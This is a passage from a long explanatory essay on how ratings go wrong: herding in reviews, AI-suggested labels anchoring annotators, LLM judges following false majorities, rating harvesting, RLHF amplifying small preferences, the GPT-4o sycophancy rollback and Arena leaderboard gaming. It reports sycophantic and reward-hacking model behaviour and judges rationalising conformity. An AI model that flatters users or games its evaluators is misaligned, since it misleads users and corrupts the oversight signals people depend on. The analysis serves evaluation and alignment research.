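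A bad first review could lower a product's average without influencing later raters, if fewer reviews follow to dilute it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vacuum cleaner is sold on two sites and later buyers on both rate it 4.5 on average, whatever the first reviewer said. On one site the first review gives five stars and 50 more reviews follow, so the average is 4.51. On the other, the first review gives one star and only ten more follow, so the average is 4.18. The averages differ by 0.33 stars even though no one has changed their judgement of the product.

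The researchers could not measure sales directly, so they inferred them from the number of reviews. They also did not assign the first reviews at random. If one shop packs a vacuum cleaner badly, its first customer and later customers are all more likely to complain. The bad first review would then be an early sign of a continuing problem, not the cause of the later complaints. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with toasters and digital cameras, and when they compared Amazon's American and Canadian sites, but those comparisons don't rule out this explanation either.

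Earlier reviews can change how customers judge a product and also who buys it, and these two effects need different remedies. A shop can address the first by asking customers to rate a product before showing them what others said, but that does nothing about the people who saw one bad review and bought something else.

### Hiding and delaying scores

The simplest remedy is to hide the scores until people have voted. Glenski and Weninger describe a comparison by Wu and Huberman of two websites, one that showed earlier ratings before people voted and one that showed them only afterwards. Opinions followed regular patterns when the ratings were hidden, but when they were visible, opinions tended to be either neutral or polarised, and new ones reinforced the old. The two sites may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

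Hiding the average rating on the review form doesn't help shops much, because most customers saw it before they bought the product. Discussion sites can hide scores more easily, but readers can still guess them if the highest-scoring comments come first. Lerman and Hogg, whose experiment Glenski and Weninger also describe, found that a random order produced the least biased ratings, though it also showed people a lot of uninteresting material.

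Hiding scores has another drawback. One suggestion in *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is to hide a comment's score for its first hour, so that one lucky early vote doesn't attract others. A commenter objects that visible scores let readers rescue comments that have been unfairly voted down. If people do correct unfair scores, as Aral believes, hiding the scores prevents those corrections as well as herding.

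A site can instead wait until it has several ratings before showing an average, as Airbnb did when it required three. Teaching slides on Park and colleagues' study recommend something similar. Waiting reduces the random error in the first average shoppers see. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, as in the earlier kettle example, the standard error of that average is 1.2 stars with one rating, 0.69 with three and 0.27 with 20. But if the first 20 buyers are all fans, their average will still be too high. Shoppers also have no average to consult while the site waits, which could slow sales of a new product.

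### Correcting the average afterwards

Where people have already seen the scores, a site can try to model how much they were influenced. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, treat each rating as a mixture of the crowd's opinion and the buyers' own:

P(next rating is *m* stars) = γ × (share of *m*-star ratings on display) + (1 − γ) × (share of buyers who really think *m* stars)

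Here γ is the strength of herding. If it is 0, everyone reports their own opinion. If it is 1, everyone copies earlier ratings, so a product whose first rating is one star keeps one star forever. Xie and colleagues prove that as long as γ stays below some limit smaller than 1, the average eventually reaches the true figure, even with a limited number of fake ratings.

"Eventually" can be a long time. When every rating counts equally, the model implies that the *n*th rating shrinks the expected error in the average by a factor of

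1 − (1 − γ)/*n*

Suppose a kettle deserves 4.0 stars but its first rating is one star. The table shows the expected average as more ratings come in.

| Ratings so far | No herding | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.70 | 2.94 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 3.97 | 3.66 | 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.19 |

One remedy is to give recent ratings more weight. If the hundredth rating counts 100 times as much as the first, the expected average after 100 ratings with γ = 0.5 is 3.94 instead of 3.66. However, unequal weights also make the average noisier. If the ratings were independent, 100 weighted this way would be about as precise as 75 weighted equally. From ratings data, Xie and colleagues estimate that suitable weights would bring the average to the true figure 41% faster on Amazon and 62% faster on TripAdvisor, where herding was stronger.

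The model assumes that buyers keep arriving with the same mix of opinions, whatever the displayed average is. But a bad first review may deter buyers, and the kettle may then never get the thousand ratings it needs to recover. The site also has to estimate γ from ordinary ratings, without planted votes. If a product gets worse or its customers change, new ratings will drift together for reasons other than copying, and the site could mistake this for herding.

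### Blind votes on AI answers

Public AI leaderboards avoid most of these problems by design. Arena hides the models' names until visitors vote, so they can't follow the ranking even if they know which model leads it. The site also chooses which models to pair, so visitors don't need ratings to decide what to try, as shoppers do, and a model with a poor early score can still get new votes.

The protection is incomplete because a regular visitor might recognise a model's style. Paid annotators who compare answers separately have the same protection, but they lose it if their employer shows them a suggested verdict to speed up the work.

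### Annotators who see a suggested label

Companies and researchers often have an AI model label data first and then ask people to check the labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects people's judgements. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts of New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

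Some workers got no help, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The majority vote of workers without help included only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% for workers who saw the suggestions. Workers followed the suggestions even when told they came from AI.

Suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would think New Yorkers cared much more about data.

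The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident. They seemed to pay as much attention as the unaided workers, because they failed the test questions about as often.

Raters are sometimes right to follow a suggestion. With 20 labels to consider, people overlook some, and a list of suggestions can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators missed that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" in Italian may be a vegetarian, and a model caught it. The project shows annotators the model's labels only after they have recorded their own, so they get the reminder and the project still has a record of what they thought without it.

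Schroeder and colleagues used whatever labels the models produced as suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the changes were improvements. Adding some deliberately wrong suggestions would help, because a reminder alone wouldn't explain why a worker accepted one.

The danger is clearer when the labels are used to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so its score was higher only because the second group's labels were closer to its own.

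### Copying and shared instructions

Annotators can agree closely without copying anyone. Annotators told to prefer answers with a safety warning will tend to pick the same answers even if they work in separate rooms.

In the same experiment, two models agreed without copying each other. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama labelled the New York excerpts separately, using the same instructions. Their labels scored 0.62 against each other, higher than either model scored against the unaided workers. They may have agreed because they had the same instructions, because they were trained on similar text, or both.

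Workers with and without suggestions had the same instructions and the same list of labels, so the instructions can't explain why those who saw suggestions chose labels so much closer to GPT-4's. A developer can detect copying by showing suggestions to a random half of annotators and comparing their labels with the other half's. Rewriting the instructions for a random half would show how much of the agreement comes from the instructions.

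The difference matters because copied votes add no information. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time, although all five will agree on only 17% of the items. If four of them copy the first, all five will always agree but will be right only 70% of the time. A developer who uses agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the second group.

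In the suggested-label experiment, agreement rose in this way. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

Annotators can also make the same mistake because they share instructions. If five of them follow the same bad rule, hiding their votes from each other won't prevent the error.

Important evidence is still missing on how many preference votes would change if annotators saw a colleague's choice. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure this, because its workers identified themes rather than choosing between two AI answers, and they saw a model's suggestions, not another person's. Specialists might also be harder to influence. The 32% effect on the news site is a poor substitute, because those users were volunteers who could ignore a comment, while an annotator has to choose.

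The evidence on names is also indirect. As an earlier section described, people rated an AI-written reply higher when they believed a person had written it, so beliefs about the source can affect ratings. We can't infer from this how much votes would change if the answers were labeled with the names of well-known chatbots.

### AI judges that know the majority's choice

AI judges are easier to test than human raters, because the same model can judge the same answers with and without a hint. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tests for bandwagon bias by telling the judge in its instructions that 90% of people think one of the answers is better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for this and other biases, using 500 pairs of answers for each. The pairs come from a collection that people had already judged, and the researchers change only details that shouldn't affect the verdict.

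AI judges often go along with what they are told most people chose, even when it is wrong. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this by adding a false claim that most people had picked the answer that was in fact wrong. Accuracy fell sharply, even for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models resisted better than ordinary ones on factual questions, but did no better on questions of preference. This fits the film experiment, in which people who knew more were harder to sway. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so the size of the drop may not apply to current judges.

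In its written reasoning, the judge usually began with an independent assessment, then mentioned that it conflicted with the majority, and ended with new standards under which the majority was right. Someone who read only the conclusion might think the judge had reached it independently.

Source names can influence AI judges too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) asked five models to judge pairs of summaries written by the same language model, but labelled one as a language model's work and the other as the work of older machine-learning software. The labels gave no information about quality, yet they shifted between 29% and 51% of decisions towards the favoured label, depending on the judging model, compared with unlabelled pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the shift for every model, to as much as 71%.

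One proposed remedy is a second model that checks the judge's reasoning for bias. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) describes a small OpenAI model that, as judge, was told that 90% of people preferred the shorter of two medical answers and chose that answer. After the checker flagged possible majority bias, the judge switched to the more detailed answer. But the checker's argument rested partly on the claim that small models tend to rely on such cues, which would be just as true if the majority had been right. The same argument could therefore also lead a judge to abandon a correct verdict.

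A judge can be right to follow the majority. A true report that 90% of people like an answer is excellent evidence if the developer wants to predict which answer people will like. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because the crowd may have been swayed by a confident tone. If the developer then adds the judge's verdict to the human votes, it counts the same opinions twice. The developer can avoid this by leaving other people's verdicts and the models' names out of the judge's instructions, and combining the judge's verdict with the human votes afterwards.

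## What happens when sellers or models are optimised for the ratings?

A small error in ratings can have large effects when sellers or models are optimised for them. Customers who give a camera a lower rating because of its price aren't trying to mislead anyone, but a seller who notices the habit can cut the price, collect better ratings and then charge more. RLHF can train a model to exploit a rating error that nobody has noticed.

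### Buying a good rating with a low price

*Harvesting Ratings* models the seller's strategy mathematically. A seller sells a product of high or low quality in two periods. Buyers learn the quality only after they buy. In the second period, new buyers see whether earlier buyers left a good rating, but not the price those buyers paid. People leave a rating only if the product was worth enough more than its price to justify the effort.

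Suppose a good product is worth $50 to buyers, a poor one is worth $30, and leaving a rating takes $5 worth of effort. Half the sellers have the good product. A seller with the poor one can either charge a low price to collect ratings or match the price of the good one.

| Strategy of a low-quality seller | First price | Rating | Second price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest ratings | $25.00 | Good | $46.29 | $71.29 |
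| Copy the good sellers' price | $41.29 | None | $30.00 | $71.29 |

The harvesting price is $25 because a buyer who pays that for a product worth $30 gains just enough to make rating it worthwhile. Buyers who pay $41.29 for the same product are disappointed and leave no rating.

The two totals are equal because harvesting becomes less profitable as more sellers do it. If every low-quality seller harvested, all products would have good ratings, and buyers would pay nothing extra for a good rating. With these numbers, the model settles at a point where low-quality sellers harvest 23% of the time and 19% of the products with a good rating are poor.

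Making it easier to leave a rating makes the problem worse. If the effort falls from $5 to $2, sellers can harvest at a higher price, so they harvest 39% of the time, and 28% of well-rated products are poor. Amazon stopped requiring raters to write a review, arguing that more ratings would reflect buyers' experience more accurately, which would be right if sellers didn't react. The hotel and Airbnb studies of requests for reviews measured who responded, but not whether sellers later changed their prices to exploit the extra ratings.

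Removing bad sellers can also backfire. With the original $5 effort, raising the share of good sellers from 10% to 30% increases harvesting from 19% to 26%, because a good rating becomes more useful for building a reputation. But harvesting falls to 8% once 70% of sellers are good.

Buyers do benefit from harvesting, because they get a $30 product for $25. If leaving a rating took $10 worth of effort, low-quality sellers would stop harvesting and a good rating would always mean a good product, but the bargains would disappear. Buyers in the model are therefore best off when ratings are only partly informative.

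The model shows that harvesting can be profitable, but it doesn't estimate how many sellers do it. *Harvesting Ratings* cites an eBay experiment in which offering buyers $1 for any rating reduced negative ratings by 22%. This fits the prediction that ratings are less informative when leaving one costs buyers less, though buyers may have left fewer negative ratings just because they were grateful for the dollar.

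A low price doesn't always improve ratings. Carnehl, Stenzel and Schmidt (2022), in *Pricing for the Stars*, point out that a high price puts off people who aren't keen on the product, leaving buyers who are more likely to enjoy it. They cite studies in which better reviews went with higher prices for books but lower prices for USB sticks. A seller has to find out which effect is stronger before using prices to manage ratings.

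Giving recent reviews more weight helps an average rating recover from herding, but Carnehl and colleagues also found a drawback. When the average responds strongly to new reviews, sellers may alternate between building up a good rating and using it to charge high prices.

### What inflated ratings do to a market

Harvesting is one cause of rating inflation, in which average ratings rise and the differences between sellers shrink. Aziz, Li and Telang, in *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, measured the effects of inflation on a food-delivery platform in a large Asian city. The platform had lowered its ratings and spread them out because many restaurants had almost the same score. In April 2017 it brought back the inflated ratings in one fairly isolated neighbourhood with 48 restaurants.

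The neighbourhood's average rating rose from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, and the variance between restaurants fell by 55%. Over the next four weeks, customers there ordered about 3.5% more than expected from the trend in the rest of the city. But they tried about 7% fewer new restaurants, and sales shifted towards places that were already popular. Aziz and colleagues think people rely more on what they already know when ratings no longer help them choose.

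The increase in orders was barely distinguishable from chance. The drop in new restaurants tried was clearer, and it was 25% when the comparison group was constructed a second way. Four weeks may also be too short to show whether customers learn to give the higher scores less weight.

No restaurant had manipulated its ratings, so the experiment shows the effects of inflation rather than its causes. It also shows why a platform might tolerate inflation. After the study, the platform restored the inflated ratings across the city and eventually the country, because its priority at that stage was increasing orders.

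### How training amplifies a small preference

In its usual formulation, RLHF looks for the language model with the highest value of

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier as a comparison between hotel guests and reviewers. The number β sets how closely training stays to the start, so a smaller β allows bigger changes. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

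starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the change in their odds:

new odds = starting odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two equally good answers, but one has headings and the reward model scores it 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model would learn this gap if the answer with headings won 55% of the votes.

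| β | Odds multiplied by | How often the trained model writes the answer with headings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 0.05, people who only slightly preferred headings get a model that almost always uses them. But if the starting model had written the answer with headings just once in every 1,000 times, the same training would raise that share to only about 5%. Real training only approximates the formula, so these numbers show the direction and possible size of the effect rather than what a particular model would do.

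The formula amplifies good qualities in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that whether training increases agreement with a user's mistake depends on how the reward scores answers that agree with the mistake and answers that correct it. In the paper's tests, public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of questions containing a user's mistake.

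They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others. Stronger optimisation can therefore make a model more truthful if the reward favours the truth.

The average reward can be a poor guide to the effect of strong training. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 2. If the starting model agrees half the time, gentle training (β = 1) reduces agreement to 28%, but strong training (β = 0.1) raises it to more than 99%, because the rare answers that score 2 then outweigh all the others. A developer who tried only gentle training would wrongly conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

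### A bias that averaging doesn't remove

A preference can enter the reward even if most raters don't share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators who are under strain, for example from reading distressing material. They suggest that such annotators may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval. If a fraction *f* of the votes come from people in this state, and it makes them more likely by δ to choose the comforting answer, the overall share of votes for it becomes

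original share + *f* × δ

Suppose the two answers are equally good and would otherwise split the votes evenly. If 20% of the votes come from strained annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer gets 53% of the votes. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would only make the 53% estimate more precise. A reward model that fits these votes exactly will score the comforting answer 0.12 higher. With β = 0.1, the trained model will write that answer 77% of the time, even though the other 80% of the votes were evenly split.

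Annotators who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors, which makes the shift harder to measure. Statisticians estimate the loss of information by dividing the number of raters by

1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ

where *n* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' judgements. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 48. The developer has 1,000 votes but only as much precision as 48 independent ones would give.

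These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that strain affects preference votes in this way. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who remove violent or abusive material, rather than people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether annotators' preferences drift during a session or after they have seen more distressing requests. If preferences stay stable after controlling for topic, model and instructions, their hypothesis becomes less likely. The arithmetic would still apply to any other bias that some annotators share, such as a liking for confident answers.

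### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

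In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

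An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeable answer 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.14. If the main reward has 60%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.02. A model that starts from even odds and is trained with β = 0.05 would then give the candid answer 94% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

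OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response.

The user trial was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. It tracked thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would probably do well in it.

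Thumbs-up ratings may be especially likely to favour sycophancy because people are rating answers to their own requests. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the person who wrote a request is more likely than an outsider to share its mistakes, and so to prefer an answer that repeats them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

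It is unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without that reward. It also considers thumbs ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned trials with users who volunteer to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI said it would also give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough by itself, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery also makes people more willing to come back.

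### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

A developer can exploit a leaderboard by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score, even without training on any votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 models that Meta tested privately on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

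Even if the versions are equally good, some will get lucky votes. If there are 27 versions and each score has a random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

To show the effect, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. They did, as one would expect for identical models, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

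The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes come in.

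New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from voters liking an irrelevant feature. If one of the 27 versions wins because it is chattier, it will keep winning as long as voters like chatty answers. LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find their best models, but this is true only if the votes measure the quality users need.

Private testing can also distort rankings based on fixed test questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how much to allow for luck when a developer may have tested versions in secret. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the best one gains less from luck. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related versions needed the same allowance as five to 19 independent ones.

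They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy on such tests. For 391 of the pairs, the difference was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming no secret testing. So a difference of a few places on a leaderboard can mean very little, even if nobody has exploited it.

Developers can also train on data from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests, judged by an AI model rather than by human votes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on similar requests, but it doesn't show how far a model would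 rise in Arena's own rankings.

The researchers accused LMArena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and recommended publishing every private score. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It promised to state this more clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

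### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick shows how much a model's ranking can depend on which version is submitted. In April 2025, an experimental version took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that people who tried the public version found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the experimental one. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

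Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and changed its rules. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

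The votes were genuine, because visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers. Some may have found its style more useful. The fall of 30 places doesn't show how much of that version's lead came from emojis rather than other differences between the versions, and the gaps between models' scores were often small. The clearest error was to treat votes for one model as evidence about another.

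### What limits sellers but not training

Sellers have only a few ways to improve their ratings without improving the product, such as cutting the price or giving better service. These cost money, and customers get some of the benefit. A language model can improve its ratings through flattery, which takes no extra resources to generate, and a user who receives bad advice with it gets nothing to make up for that.

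Training can also raise scores in ways nobody has thought of. It can increase any feature that the reward model responds to and the language model can produce, including the resemblance to other models' writing that Fein and colleagues found. If a developer removes the reward for one irrelevant feature, training may exploit another, a failure known as reward bias substitution.

Harvesting limits itself because buyers learn to trust good ratings less when too many poor products have them. But a reward model that stays fixed during training keeps giving high scores to flattering answers however common they become, so the limits have to come from β, from the other rewards or from a developer who stops the training.

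Rules work better against sellers and leaderboard entrants, whose manipulation is usually deliberate. A shop can ban sellers who pay for good reviews, and a leaderboard can reject customised models. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but they didn't prevent sycophancy because the release tests didn't check whether the model followed them.

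## Can irrelevant features be removed by statistical adjustment?

A shop or developer can estimate how much an irrelevant feature has moved its ratings and subtract that amount, without changing the rating form, replacing raters or collecting new ratings. This can also correct for differences between raters. But it can't show the size of an error that all the raters share, and training a model on corrected scores can create new errors.

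### Harsh and lenient reviewers

Suppose Ann and Ben often review the same restaurants, and Ann always gives one star less. She then gives four stars to a place that only she has visited, and he gives four to one that only he has visited. Adding half a star to Ann's score and taking half a star off Ben's adjusts for the difference in their standards, giving 4.5 and 3.5. The restaurants they have both reviewed show the size of that difference, but not whether Ann is too harsh or Ben too generous, so dividing the adjustment equally between them is a choice.

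Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, made similar corrections to 134,730 Yelp reviews of 4,101 restaurants in Seattle. They inferred each reviewer's harshness from characteristics such as how many reviews the person had written and whether they usually reviewed that kind of restaurant. They then scored each restaurant as a reviewer with average characteristics would, because differences in harshness are also only relative here.

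They also gave more weight to reliable reviewers. If reviewers' errors are independent, the best weight for a review is one divided by the square of that reviewer's typical error. In one version of the model, the typical error was 0.929 stars for "elite" reviewers, whom Yelp recognises for frequent and well-written reviews, and 0.985 stars for everyone else. An elite review should therefore count only about 12% more than any other review.

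Changes in the restaurants mattered more. A restaurant that got two stars one year and four the next has the same average as one that went from four to two, but most diners would prefer the first. In the model, a restaurant's quality typically drifts by 0.12 to 0.13 stars per quarter, or about a quarter of a star over a year. Recent reviews therefore deserve more weight, but each new review changes a simple average less as reviews accumulate.

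By the end of the period the data covers, between 19% and 41% of the simple averages differed from the adjusted ones by more than 0.15 stars. The range is wide because ratings tended to fall as a restaurant got older, and Dai and colleagues couldn't tell why from the data. The adjusted rating should fall too if the food got worse, but the adjustment should cancel the fall if later reviewers were harsher, so they calculated it both ways. They tested the method in simulations that followed its own assumptions, but had no independent measure of the restaurants' quality. Their results therefore show how much the adjustment changes ratings, but not how much it improves them.

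Subtracting a reviewer's usual leniency also can't recover distinctions the reviewer never made. Someone who gives every restaurant five stars provides no information about which is best. *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) compared two groups of Yelp users who had rated at least five restaurants. The harshest quarter gave fewer than 3.38 stars on average and used all five ratings about equally often. The most lenient quarter averaged more than 4.33 stars and mostly gave five.

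The researchers took 3,146 restaurants with more than 200 ratings each. They repeatedly drew 20 reviewers per restaurant from one group, ranked the restaurants by those reviewers' scores, and checked the ranking against the full Yelp scores. Harsh reviewers correctly placed 59% of the restaurants with 4.5 stars, and lenient ones placed 49%. For restaurants with 3.5 stars, the figures were 56% and 52%. Guessing would correctly place 24% of the 4.5-star restaurants and 22% of the 3.5-star ones.

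Stoikov and colleagues suggest that Yelp could publish a separate "critics" score from harsh reviewers. But they measured accuracy against the Yelp score, which is an average of ratings. Their test shows that harsh reviewers are better at predicting that average, and if reviewers in general mark restaurants down for high prices, a reviewer who does the same will look accurate.

### Subtracting style from preference votes

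Choosing between two answers already cancels out a rater's harshness, but not a liking for long or formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena's style control tries to remove the effect of that liking from the ranking:

1. For every vote, count the tokens, headings, bold passages and lists in both answers.
2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.
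3. Divide each difference by its standard deviation across all votes, so that the weights for length and headings are comparable.
4. Add these differences to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate their weights together with the models' scores.
5. Rank the models by their scores, leaving out the style terms.

The formula in the fourth step is

P(A wins) = σ(*a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …)

where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, each *z* is a style difference, each γ is its weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. The estimate can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model sometimes writes a longer answer than its rival and sometimes a shorter one. If it wins more often when its answer is longer, length gets a positive weight.

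When Arena first applied this in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest weight. The adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and tone in April 2025, and estimated a weight of 0.238 for length. They presumably used the same scale as before, on which one unit is one standard deviation of the relative difference. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, an answer that is one unit longer should win with probability

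1 / (1 + e^(−0.238)) = 0.559

or 56% of the time. That is worth about 41 points on the usual leaderboard scale. One unit doesn't correspond to a fixed number of words. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, it would mean an answer 1.86 times as long as the other.

Tone had much smaller weights, from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one, and the weight for emojis was almost zero. But in the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Those votes aren't adjusted for length or for which model wrote the answer, so cheerful answers may have won partly because strong models tend to write cheerfully. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Voters who asked for insults and got them were rewarding answers that followed their request, but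 style control would treat this as an effect of tone.

### How stable are the weights?

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer estimates from a different set of voters and models. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model to be an assistant, and people at a conference and online compared the resulting models. The agents then received the votes on their own models, trained those models further and entered them in a second round. The brackets in the table contain 95% intervals.

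| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

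An answer one standard deviation longer would win 54% of the time in the first round and 60% in the second. The intervals are wide because the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so the length estimates are broadly compatible with Arena's. The weights for lists are clearly larger than Arena's, and the weight for bold disappeared between rounds. A developer can't safely use one leaderboard's weights to correct another. Even equal weights could mean different things, because the standard deviation depends on the answers in each dataset.

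NVIDIA made the base model and also trained its own assistant from it. In the first round, that assistant led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161 in the raw ratings, but style control reduced the lead to one point, 1,095 to 1,094.

In the second round, the median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's style-controlled deficit against NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. Style control should already have discounted the extra length. Either the longer answers were much better, which is plausible because the old ones were about 50 words long, or using a single weight for length discounted it too little. Huang and colleagues' ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

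### Does adjustment make rankings more accurate?

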